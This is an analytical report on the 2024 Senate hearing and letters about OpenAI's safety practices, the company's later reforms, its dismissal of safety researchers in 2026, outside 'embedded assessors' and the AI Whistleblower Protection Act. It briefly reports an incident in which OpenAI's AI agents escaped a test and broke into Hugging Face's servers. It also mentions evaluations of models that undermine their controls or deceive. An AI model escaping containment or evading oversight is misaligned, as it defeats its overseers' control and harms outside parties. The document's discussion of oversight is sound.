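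The other witnesses were less interested in forecasting. Mitchell said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system, and preferred to ask how well a system did particular tasks. Harris thought the date hardly mattered to the senators, because people who worried about extinction and people who worried about bias wanted much the same laws. Saunders's number therefore remains one informed person's opinion, but it helps explain why he resigned, since he said he was uncomfortable working for an organisation that would not take such odds seriously.

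### Toner's two examples

Toner wrote in her prepared statement, *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she cited two incidents that the press had already reported.

The first was a test in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board to review new models. Toner said that while Microsoft was planning the launch of GPT-4, it gave the model to tens of thousands of users in India without the safety board's approval. Warren and Trahan had cited the same incident in August, describing it as a test in Microsoft's Bing search engine.

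News of the Indian test first came out in February 2023. Futurism reported that testers in India had complained about the Bing chatbot on Microsoft's forum by late November 2022, more than two months before the chatbot launched in the West. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who later testified alongside Altman, had pointed out the posts. Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India seemed to have had the chatbot for months. A Microsoft spokesperson then seemed to confirm to Futurism that the company had tested it early. So when Altman appeared before the subcommittee that May, the senators could have known about the test, though probably not that it lacked the safety board's approval.

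Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* says that the two companies established the board's processes in 2021, well before any law required them, and had used them to review several advanced models, including GPT-4. This is compatible with Toner's account if the board reviewed GPT-4 after Microsoft had given Indian users access to it but before its public release. According to Altman's timetable, OpenAI was still testing the model in November 2022.

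A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 put most of the blame on Microsoft. OpenAI had advised against the Indian test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If so, the incident is poor evidence that OpenAI was careless about safety. But it supports Toner's argument, because a partner with a product to launch ignored the board and the board could not stop it.

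Toner's other example was GPT-4o, which she said OpenAI had launched the day before a Google event that it knew might upstage the model. She said people inside the company had since complained that they could not fully carry out its safety commitments, but made clear that these complaints came after she left the board. Her sworn testimony therefore adds no first-hand evidence to the Post's reporting on the one-week tests, to which OpenAI had already responded by denying that it cut corners.

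### Was Altman's testimony accurate?

Hawley's questions to Toner were the closest the senators came to checking what Altman had told them.

He started with Toner's statement earlier in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, and asked her to elaborate. Toner said she would, as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed, and named the deployment safety board as one process she had in mind. She mentioned Microsoft's breach again. She also said the Preparedness Framework was a good idea, but she worried that OpenAI had reassigned the respected expert it brought in to run that work.

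She never said what Altman had told the board or what was wrong with it, and Hawley did not press her. This was probably the most valuable information she had that was not public. A subpoena might have protected her legally if she answered, and the senators could also have offered to hear her in private. A few minutes earlier, Blumenthal had told her that he was "very respectful" of the limits on what she could discuss.

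Hawley then read out two passages from Altman's May 2023 testimony. In the first, Altman said that OpenAI made significant efforts to build safety into its systems at all levels. In the second, he said that before releasing any new system, the company tested it extensively, brought in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits", improved the model's behaviour and set up robust monitoring. Hawley asked Toner whether this was accurate in her experience.

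Toner replied that "it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way". She said the question was "how much is enough", who decided that, and what incentives they had.

A former director who had fallen out with Altman declined, under oath, to call his testimony false, and OpenAI could fairly cite her answer in its defence. But it was easy for her to agree with him because he had promised little. Almost any serious programme of testing would count as "extensive", a word that sets no clear minimum for how long or thorough the tests must be.

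OpenAI's own record shows how broadly the word can be applied. In 2023, Altman gave GPT-4 as his main example and said that OpenAI had worked on its safety for more than six months. A year later, the company did its evaluations of GPT-4o for catastrophic risk in one week. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because the six months also covered other kinds of testing and improvements to the model, but Altman could have used the same sentence about both launches.

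"Independent audits" was the one phrase specific enough for Hawley to check. He could have asked Toner who had audited OpenAI's models and whether the board ever saw the results. Hawley was presumably quoting Altman's spoken remarks, because the matching sentence in the written testimony on OpenAI's website mentions only outside experts who gave "feedback". Elsewhere in that document, Altman cited an evaluation of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, which tested whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. He called it "preliminary", so it is debatable whether it amounted to an audit.

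Toner suggested better tests, though she said she was speaking about the whole industry rather than particular incidents at OpenAI. One was whether the safety team helped plan the product from the start or received it a couple of weeks before the launch. Another was who was in the room when the company made a decision, and what information they had. A company can answer such questions with names and dates, which lawmakers can then compare with its records.

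Hawley finally asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said that depended on how fast the company's research moved. She had serious concerns if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong.

### Which claims carry the most weight?

Perjury law gives witnesses a strong reason not to lie, but testimony that repeats a newspaper report or makes a prediction is still not first-hand evidence. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the hearing, so the last column of the table relies mostly on its statements elsewhere.

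| Claim | Basis | OpenAI's position or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of staff could have stolen GPT-4 (Saunders) | First-hand knowledge | In 2023 Altman wrote that OpenAI had controls against insider theft. |
| OpenAI chose launch dates before deciding on safety work (Saunders) | Partly first-hand, with no launch named | OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o. |
| The Superalignment team struggled for resources (Saunders) | First-hand until February 2024 | Kwon wrote that the computing pledge covered safety work across the company. |
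| The exit agreement threatened employees' equity (Saunders) | First-hand knowledge | Vox published the documents. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024 and said it had never cancelled vested equity. |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval (Toner) | Press reports, though she was on the board at the time | Microsoft later admitted it, according to the New York Times. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test. |
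| OpenAI hurried GPT-4o (Toner) | Press reports from after she left | OpenAI conceded that the launch was stressful for staff but defended its testing. |
| A 10 percent chance of catastrophically dangerous AI within about three years (Saunders) | Forecast | None |
| OpenAI will not be ready in time (Saunders) | Opinion | Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving. |

The security claim stands out because it was specific, first-hand and largely new. The claim about the exit agreement is better supported, but it was already public.

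Mitchell and Harris showed that the pressures OpenAI's critics described also existed at larger companies, though neither could confirm anything about OpenAI itself. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) recalled that promotions and raises at Google depended on launching things, so she and her colleagues turned a safety practice into something they could launch. They invented the "model card", a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Harris told the senators that someone he met early in his time at Facebook avoided safety teams because nothing happened when people there did their jobs well, so they could never show results at a performance review.

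### Dangers that break no law

Saunders, Toner and Mitchell all argued that whistleblower law would fail many people who tried to warn the public about AI. Many worrying practices were legal because few rules governed AI, a problem that the June open letter had raised and Toner explained most clearly. She said an employee who reported such a practice would have to guess whether it was, for example, enough of a financial issue for the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect them.

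For example, leaving a powerful model with the security weaknesses that Saunders described may well break no law, and an engineer who works on access controls has no particular reason to know whether the company misled its investors about the danger.

Toner said that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Congress could therefore close the gap in protection by requiring companies to secure and test their models, because an employee who reported a failure would then be reporting a breach of the law. Alternatively, it could protect warnings about serious danger even where no law applied, as Saunders asked.

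Mitchell raised a problem that neither approach would solve. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a good reason, so a company can easily punish a whistleblower and claim another motive. She thought this made the current protections "virtually meaningless", though she said she was not a legal expert. She had also had to teach herself when speaking up would breach a confidentiality agreement. At the hearing she described a potential whistleblower as alone against a rich company's lawyers, and said she wished there were an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question.

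The witnesses were vague about the hardest part of their proposal, which is deciding which disclosures the law should protect. Every new AI model carries some risk, and reasonable colleagues can disagree about how much. A law that protected any disclosure about any risk would let one unhappy employee decide which secrets a company could keep, much as Joshua Achiam had feared when he read the June open letter. Saunders's call for official points of contact suggests a sensible compromise, because a confidential report to a government expert is far less likely to help a thief or a rival than a post on social media. But Congress would still have to decide how serious a danger must be, and how sure the employee must be of it, for the law to protect a report.

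No senator asked about that. Blumenthal agreed that failing to build safety features might be legal, and that whistleblower law, read strictly, might therefore not cover it. He called this "a very important point" and moved on to how companies reward their staff.

### What the witnesses proposed

The witnesses' remedies overlapped a good deal:

- Whistleblowing: legal protection for people who report dangers, and a clear place to report them. Mitchell wanted a body that would do for technology workers what the SEC does for people in finance, and suggested that companies explain employees' rights during orientation.
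- Outside testing: independent tests both before and after release, with shared results. Toner suggested a federal authority to license auditors.
- Disclosure: required reports on training data, safety tests, internal use of models and real-world incidents. Mitchell wanted companies to document every stage from preparing the data to deployment.
- Licensing and oversight: Harris wanted companies to register and obtain licences for their AI systems, and Saunders supported an independent oversight body.
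- Liability: Harris wanted the law to hold AI companies responsible for harm their products cause, and Toner wanted Congress to clarify who is responsible.
- Labelling: Harris wanted hard-to-remove marks that identify AI-generated content.
- Government capacity: Toner and Mitchell asked for research money, and Toner for faster hiring of technical experts.

Outside audits would have most directly addressed the problem Hawley had run into. Toner wrote that without them, lawmakers must "rely on companies' own representations" about what they do and why it is safe. Mitchell added that auditors could work under confidentiality agreements, which answers the usual objection about trade secrets.

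Audits would also have limits. Toner wrote that the science of measuring AI risk was "extremely immature" and that nobody had agreed on a way to assess a model's dangers. An auditor in 2024 could have told Congress how long OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o, which tests it ran and whether it followed its own procedure, but would have had much more trouble judging whether those tests were enough. Toner did not think this justified waiting, since the companies kept building more capable systems despite the same uncertainty.

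Blumenthal asked the panel about two common objections, that regulation would slow innovation and that it would help China. Toner argued that China already regulated AI heavily and was struggling to get advanced chips. She also said that rules could encourage innovation, as when banks developed better security after becoming responsible for credit card fraud. Saunders thought a major AI disaster would damage the industry more than regulation would, as Chernobyl had damaged nuclear power. Only Mitchell described in detail how a rule could backfire. She said that if a law stopped developers from inferring people's gender, they might be unable to show that a model did not discriminate by gender. She preferred laws that set a goal and let companies work out how to meet it.

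Harris was more worried that companies would weaken any law before it passed. He said lobbyists in California had persuaded legislators at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which made the requirements voluntary. He criticized the White House commitments for also being voluntary, and saw "very little clear progress" on them.

### Where the time went

Seven senators asked questions, and only Blumenthal and Hawley asked about events inside OpenAI. The others had subjects of their own:

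- Dick Durbin asked whether the government had enough expertise to regulate AI.
- John Kennedy asked about labels, licences and liability.
- Amy Klobuchar asked about payment for journalists and fake videos of election candidates.
- Alex Padilla asked about the agreements that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had recently signed with the US AI Safety Institute, and then about training data.
- Marsha Blackburn asked about Meta's use of people's posts, and about AI systems that act on their own.

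Blumenthal also spent much of his second round on foreign interference in elections, California's bills, sexual images of children and open-source models. These were pressing issues, and Harris had worked on several of them. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, lists election security, deepfakes and voice-cloning scams among the lawmakers' concerns, along with dangerous future AI and whistleblower protection. But time was short, since rounds lasted five minutes and a Senate vote called members away.

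Saunders benefited least from this arrangement, although he had the most recent experience at OpenAI. No senator directed a question to him in the first round. Only Blumenthal did so later, first asking whether he agreed with Jan Leike's resignation posts.

Padilla's questions were the most useful of those from the other five senators, because they concerned something OpenAI had agreed to do. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreement, but neither knew its details. Toner said its success would depend on when the institute got access to models and what kind of access it got. She expected much of the testing to happen in private, so she advised Congress to keep asking the institute whether it had the access, staff and money it needed.

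No senator asked for OpenAI's documents during the hearing or proposed a subpoena. Nobody suggested calling Altman back to respond to Saunders and Toner. The senators did not mention the summer's letters to OpenAI, the Kwon letter or the 20 percent computing pledge, even though two of the witnesses could have helped them judge the company's answers. Blumenthal added studies to the record, but the ones he and Harris discussed were about shrinking safety teams at technology companies and sexual images made with AI.

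Blumenthal and Hawley were trying to build support for legislation, and they wanted witnesses who could explain why voluntary promises were not enough. They could make that case without establishing exactly what had happened at one company, and Blumenthal said they were "not singling out one or another". The hearing was therefore a poor way to find out whether OpenAI had told Congress the truth.

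Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on competing with China. Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential".

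## What OpenAI changed, and whether the inquiries caused it

OpenAI changed several of its practices in 2024, and some of the changes closely matched what lawmakers had asked for. This is weak evidence that the inquiries caused them, because the company was also under pressure from reporters, former employees and a complaint to the SEC to make similar changes.

### A test for giving credit

The inquiries deserve credit for a change if it meets three conditions:

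1. OpenAI made the change after lawmakers got in touch.
2. The company, or someone else who would know, named the inquiries as a reason.
3. No other pressure explains the change as well.

The earliest known contact was on 19 July 2024, when Grassley's staff spoke with OpenAI's. The inquiries almost certainly did not cause anything the company did before then.

OpenAI's silence about its reasons is weaker evidence. Executives rarely say publicly that a senator persuaded them to change something, and the company had an obvious interest in presenting its reforms as its own idea.

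Five other pressures compete with the inquiries as explanations:

- The press had exposed the exit agreements in May and the one-week tests of GPT-4o in July.
- Senior safety staff had resigned, and current and former employees had signed the open letter of 4 June.
- Whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, which could fine the company. The lawmakers who wrote letters could not.
- California's legislature was about to vote on a bill to regulate AI broadly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024).
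- OpenAI was seeking money from investors in September at a reported valuation of $150 billion, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety Committee* (2024).

Press coverage and pressure from Congress reinforced each other, since the five senators took most of their questions from newspaper reports and newspapers then covered their letter. It is therefore easier to show that OpenAI would probably have made a change without Congress than to show that Congress did not affect the change's timing or form.

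### Reforms that came before the letters

Two of the reforms that OpenAI described to lawmakers fail the test on timing alone.

Kwon dated the Integrity Line, OpenAI's anonymous hotline, to March 2024, but OpenAI (2026) gives the date as April on its website. The company may have set up the line in March and announced it in April. Either way, it opened at least eleven weeks before Grassley's staff called.

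OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses in May, within a week of Vox's first report on them. Leaked contracts and bad publicity explain that decision well. But the inquiries got the company to repeat the promise in a signed letter to senators, a more formal record than a post on X.

### The July notice to staff

Kwon also told the senators that OpenAI had sent staff a follow-up message about the clauses and updated its documents in July, according to Warren and Trahan's letter on the U.S. Senate website. OpenAI has not published the message or given its exact date, and the date matters a good deal:

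- If OpenAI sent the message before 13 July, it acted before the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC became public and before any known contact with Congress.
- If it sent the message between 13 and 18 July, the SEC complaint is the likeliest reason.
- If it sent the message on or after 19 July, it already knew that Grassley's staff wanted to see its agreements, and from 22 July it also had the Schatz letter.

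Even if we use the last of these dates, the SEC complaint would remain a strong alternative explanation. A company that expected an investigation would have good reason to correct its paperwork first. OpenAI was also already defending itself on this subject in July, when its spokeswoman Hannah Wong said it had "made important changes to our departure process", the Press Herald reported.

The inquiries probably did not cause the July update, because OpenAI had already promised in May to change its exit paperwork. They may have hastened it by days or weeks, since a request for documents gives a company's lawyers a reason to check those documents for problems.

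### The agreement with the US AI Safety Institute

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company's memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "access to major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

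The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Three weeks before they were announced, Warren and Trahan had asked whether the agreement would let the institute delay or stop a release. NIST, which houses the institute, mentioned no such power in its announcement, and a non-binding document could hardly have created one.

The agreement came five weeks after the five senators asked OpenAI to commit its next model to government testing, but there are two good reasons to doubt that it was a response to them.

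Kwon told the senators on 31 July, nine days after their letter, that the company was already "moving towards an agreement", so the talks had very likely started before the letter. None of the three letters went to Anthropic, which signed the same kind of agreement and announced it on the same day as OpenAI. This is the closest the events of 2024 come to a controlled comparison. It is imperfect, because the two companies may have signed for different reasons, but it shows that an AI company could accept such terms without receiving a letter from Congress.

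NIST linked the agreements to President Biden's executive order on AI and to the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. Reuters mentioned regulatory scrutiny in general and the upcoming vote in California.

The letters may have affected when the public learned of the talks. Altman disclosed them on 1 August, the day after Kwon described them to the senators and four weeks before the institute announced anything. His disclosure would have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to abandon the talks.

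### The Safety and Security Committee

On 16 September, the day before the Senate hearing, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

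Altman left the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), so the chief executive no longer helped lead a review of his own company's decisions. The committee also gained authority over launches. When OpenAI created it in May, its job was to make recommendations to the board. After the change, managers would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

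OpenAI has described the committee's authority over launches in two slightly different ways. In September 2024 it wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". A few months later, in an update on its voluntary commitments for a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "has the authority to delay a release". The second wording is stronger, but OpenAI did not explain in either passage whether the committee's four directors could hold back a model that the other directors wanted to release.

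OpenAI announced the change in mid-September, the day before a hearing, roughly on the schedule it had set in May. It had given the committee 90 days to review the company's safety processes, and promised to publish an update once the board had considered the results. The 90 days ended in late August. OpenAI may well have picked the exact day to get ahead of bad news. It credited the committee's review for the change and did not mention Congress.

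The timetable does not explain why Altman left the committee, since a 90-day review could have ended with him still on it. The inquiries are a more plausible explanation. In July the five senators had asked whether independent experts would have a role in OpenAI's governance, and they named this committee as an example. Eight weeks later, Altman had left the committee and a professor of machine learning was chairing it.

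The senators' question may have strengthened the case for removing Altman from the safety committee, but it is unlikely to have been the only reason. Journalists had been calling the arrangement self-policing since before OpenAI answered the senators. Investors considering a very large stake may also have wanted stronger oversight, though there is no public evidence that they asked for it.

The committee's members were independent of OpenAI's managers, but it was still a committee of the company's board. The senators would have got an expert with real authority, though not an outsider who could report to the public.

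OpenAI made other promises in the same announcement, including tighter limits on which staff could see sensitive information, more people for round-the-clock security, and more testing by independent organisations. These overlap with the senators' questions about theft and outside testing, but any competent safety review would have covered the same subjects, so the overlap is weak evidence that the inquiries caused them.

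### The policy on raising concerns

In October 2024, OpenAI published the three-page policy that tells staff how to report problems. No other leading AI company had made its internal whistleblowing policy public, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies.

The policy answered some of the questions lawmakers had asked that summer. The five senators wanted to know who OpenAI's whistleblower channels reported to. OpenAI (2024) told staff that they could go to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, and that the company would pass certain kinds of complaint directly to the board's audit committee. It also banned attempts to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously.

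Of these changes, the publication of OpenAI's retaliation policy is the most likely to have resulted from the inquiries. Warren and Trahan had asked in August for the employee handbook and its rules on retaliation, and OpenAI published its policy two months later. No competitor had published such a policy, so OpenAI was not copying one.

OpenAI may have adapted its web page about the policy from the text it prepared for Congress. Kwon told the senators that the handbook "expressly prohibits harassment and retaliation" against employees who raise issues. The web page uses the same five words and follows much the same order as his letter. However, both passages could equally have come from an older internal document, and OpenAI revised the web page in 2026, so the similarity does not prove much.

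AIWI linked the publication to public concern about the non-disparagement agreements and did not mention the lawmakers. The SEC complaint may also have prompted it, because OpenAI could use a published promise that staff may go to the agency as evidence of good faith.

The 2024 policy left two gaps that mattered to the people who had complained to Congress:

- OpenAI promised not to stop staff from talking to agencies "charged with the enforcement of any laws". Congress makes laws and does not enforce them, so an employee who wanted to call Grassley's office could not be sure that the promise applied.
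- It defined AI safety concerns as violations of a law or company policy. It sent complaints about launches and other business decisions to the teams responsible for them. An employee who thought one week was too short to test GPT-4o would probably have had to take that complaint to the people who had set the schedule.

OpenAI largely closed the first gap and narrowed the second in January 2026, when it replaced the policy with a 13-page version. OpenAI (2026) named Congress among the outside authorities staff may report to without telling the company first. It also created a category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith worry that a product could cause harm, even if no rule is broken. The compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and may send them to senior leaders or the Safety and Security Committee.

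AIWI had sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations on the old policy and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them. AIWI still found no way for staff to appeal a decision or go straight to the committee, and no assurance that the promises against retaliation were legally enforceable. The policy also didn't commit OpenAI to reporting how often people use the system, a figure Warren and Trahan had asked for in 2024.

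The inquiries had little to do with this revision. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun rewriting the policy before receiving the recommendations, and the new text refers to a California AI safety law that already required companies to protect whistleblowers.

### Did the assurances last?

OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, the same month it revised its policy protecting people who raise concerns. The timing is not evidence of retaliation, and the policy does not prevent the company from dismissing a safety executive for other reasons.

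OpenAI faced a more serious test at the start of October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

A week later, the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory groups. They denied wrongdoing and wrote that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company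 added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI has not made public what information it thinks the researchers mishandled. Their own accounts differ from one another:

- Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, the testing organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July, when the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job.
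- Balesni was working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could see because of an IT error, and reported it within minutes.

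The last two details come from an opinion article, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Koch leads AIWI and argues that OpenAI punished people for the openness it had promised.

OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, took this account from a letter in which House Democrats questioned the dismissals. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, though they may look like an attempt to hide something. They also make it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained.

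Even if the researchers' account is accurate, OpenAI may not have broken its written assurances of 2024. Kwon had promised that staff could raise concerns inside the company and with government agencies, but METR and Redwood Research are private organisations. OpenAI's 2026 policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so the company could dismiss someone for how they spoke to an outside tester and still claim to have followed its own rules.

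That defence is weaker for Korbak, whose job included talking to METR. An employee in his position needs to know in advance which conversations the company has authorised. If OpenAI decides this afterwards, staff will reasonably say as little as possible, which is the effect the three researchers described. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by naming the rule each of them broke, without revealing the information involved.

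OpenAI seems to have done better at keeping an older assurance about exit agreements. All three researchers publicly criticised the company under their own names within about a week of losing their jobs. Anyone who had signed the exit agreement of early 2024 would have risked their vested equity by doing so. The three researchers' exit terms are not public, but their letter suggests that OpenAI has not gone back to using vested equity to keep former staff quiet.

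### Outside assessors in November 2026

About six weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI gave outsiders far more access than lawmakers had asked about in 2024. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced agreements for staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to work inside the company as "embedded assessors". METR, the organisation at the centre of Korbak's dismissal, would therefore get a closer view of OpenAI's work.

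Each organisation has its own task:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. Their work covers training, testing and use inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can choose its own priorities within that run.
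- Transluce will spend six weeks on site and judge how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked more like contract work than an independent assessment.

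The senators had asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) shows why that question no longer covers the main danger. Testers who see only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it happened much earlier in development.

| | What lawmakers asked about in 2024 | US AI Safety Institute agreement (August 2024) | Embedded assessors (November 2026) |
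|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent experts and government agencies | A government body | Four private organisations |
| When | Before release | Before and after release | Mainly during training and internal use |
| Power to delay a release | Warren and Trahan asked if the institute would have it | None announced | None announced |
| Findings for the public | The senators asked for published assessments of released models | None promised in the announcement | Public reports, which OpenAI can partly redact |

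How much the public learns will depend on the publication rules. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

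The limits on Apollo's work are real, but Apollo can describe them publicly. That is much better than what the senators got in 2024, when Kwon gave them a count of the experts who had examined GPT-4o.

Critics compared the programme with a more recent promise by Altman, who in September 2026 had endorsed giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed, though he welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. The criticism is fair, since access to selected records for a few weeks or months is much less than an employee has.

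The 2024 letters were not the reason for these agreements. Altman's promise followed a similar one from Anthropic. OpenAI said the programme fulfilled an accord that it and other AI companies had reached with the White House in September, which included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The Hugging Face incident had also made it much harder for the company to argue that its own checks were enough.

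### How much credit the inquiries deserve

No change at OpenAI meets all three conditions. The company never publicly cited the inquiries as a reason for any reform, and every reform that came after them has at least one good alternative explanation.

| Change | Part the inquiries played | Confidence | What could change this judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity Line (March or April 2024) | Recorded it | High | Evidence of earlier contact with Congress |
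| Release from non-disparagement clauses (May 2024) | Recorded it | High | Evidence of earlier contact with Congress |
| Follow-up notice to staff (July 2024) | May have hastened it | Low | The date of the notice |
| US AI Safety Institute agreement (August 2024) | Probably recorded it, and may have brought the talks into the open sooner | Moderate | The date the talks began |
| Independent safety committee (September 2024) | May have helped to remove Altman | Low | Drafts of the committee's review from before 22 July |
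| Published policy on raising concerns (October 2024) | Plausibly hastened it | Low to moderate | Internal messages about why OpenAI published it |
| Revised policy and outside assessors (2026) | Little or none | Fairly high | Internal messages that cite the 2024 letters |

OpenAI holds nearly all of the evidence in the last column. Until some of it becomes public, the most likely effect of the inquiries is that OpenAI disclosed its talks with the institute, its rules on retaliation and the status of its old contracts sooner or more formally. Altman's departure from the safety committee is the only case in which the inquiries may also have helped change who could stop a release.

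## Bills, laws and further inquiries that followed

The inquiries' effects are easier to trace in proposed laws than in OpenAI's conduct. On 15 May 2025, Senator Grassley introduced a bill to protect people who report dangers from AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz as co-sponsors. All six senators except Coons had visibly taken part in the 2024 inquiries. Grassley and Schatz had written to Altman, and Blackburn, Klobuchar and Hawley had questioned witnesses at the September hearing.

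By early December 2026, there was no public sign that either chamber had passed the bill. Members of Congress were still writing to OpenAI, often to ask for things lawmakers had wanted two years earlier.

### From a letter to a bill

Grassley's staff listed his letter to Altman as background when he introduced the bill, and again in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The main argument for the bill also concerned the subject of that letter. The Office of Senator Chris Coons, in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) both blamed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging AI workers from talking to the government.

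Grassley's letter was only partly responsible for the bill. He wrote the letter after whistleblowers gave him their complaint to the SEC, and he might have proposed a bill without writing it. The open letter of June 2024 also contributed. When 22 groups endorsed the bill in 2025, they wrote that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", which had been the open letter's central point.

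By then Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee and could have tried to subpoena the contracts that OpenAI had not handed over in 2024, but there is no public sign that he did. The bill would make those contracts less important, because no agreement could take away the rights it created.

### What the bill would protect

Section 3 of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish people for making certain reports about AI. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and applies to companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

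The report must concern one of three things, or something the person reasonably believes to be one of them:

- a security weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

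The clause on danger would fill the gap that the open letter described, because it would apply even if the employer had broken no law. Its key phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues note that the phrase has been used for decades and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking.

Both adjectives still limit the protection. An employee with a general fear that AI will escape human control would struggle to show a "specific" danger. The drafting may also be flawed, because the violation is the failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. A strict court might therefore deny protection to an engineer who reports a danger to a manager before the company has had a chance to deal with it.

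People could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report inside the company, to a supervisor or someone with authority to fix the problem. The bill does not cover reports to journalists, the public or private safety organisations, so it would not have protected the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 for contacts with outsiders. Joshua Achiam had objected to the open letter on the grounds that safety staff might publish whatever secrets they saw fit, and this limit addresses much of that objection.

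A person who suffered retaliation would follow these steps:

1. They complain to the Secretary of Labor.
2. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, they can sue in a federal court and have a jury decide the case.
3. If they win, they get their job back with the same seniority, twice the pay they lost, with interest, and compensation that includes their legal costs.

An employer could not force them into private arbitration first, as OpenAI's exit agreement would have done with most disputes.

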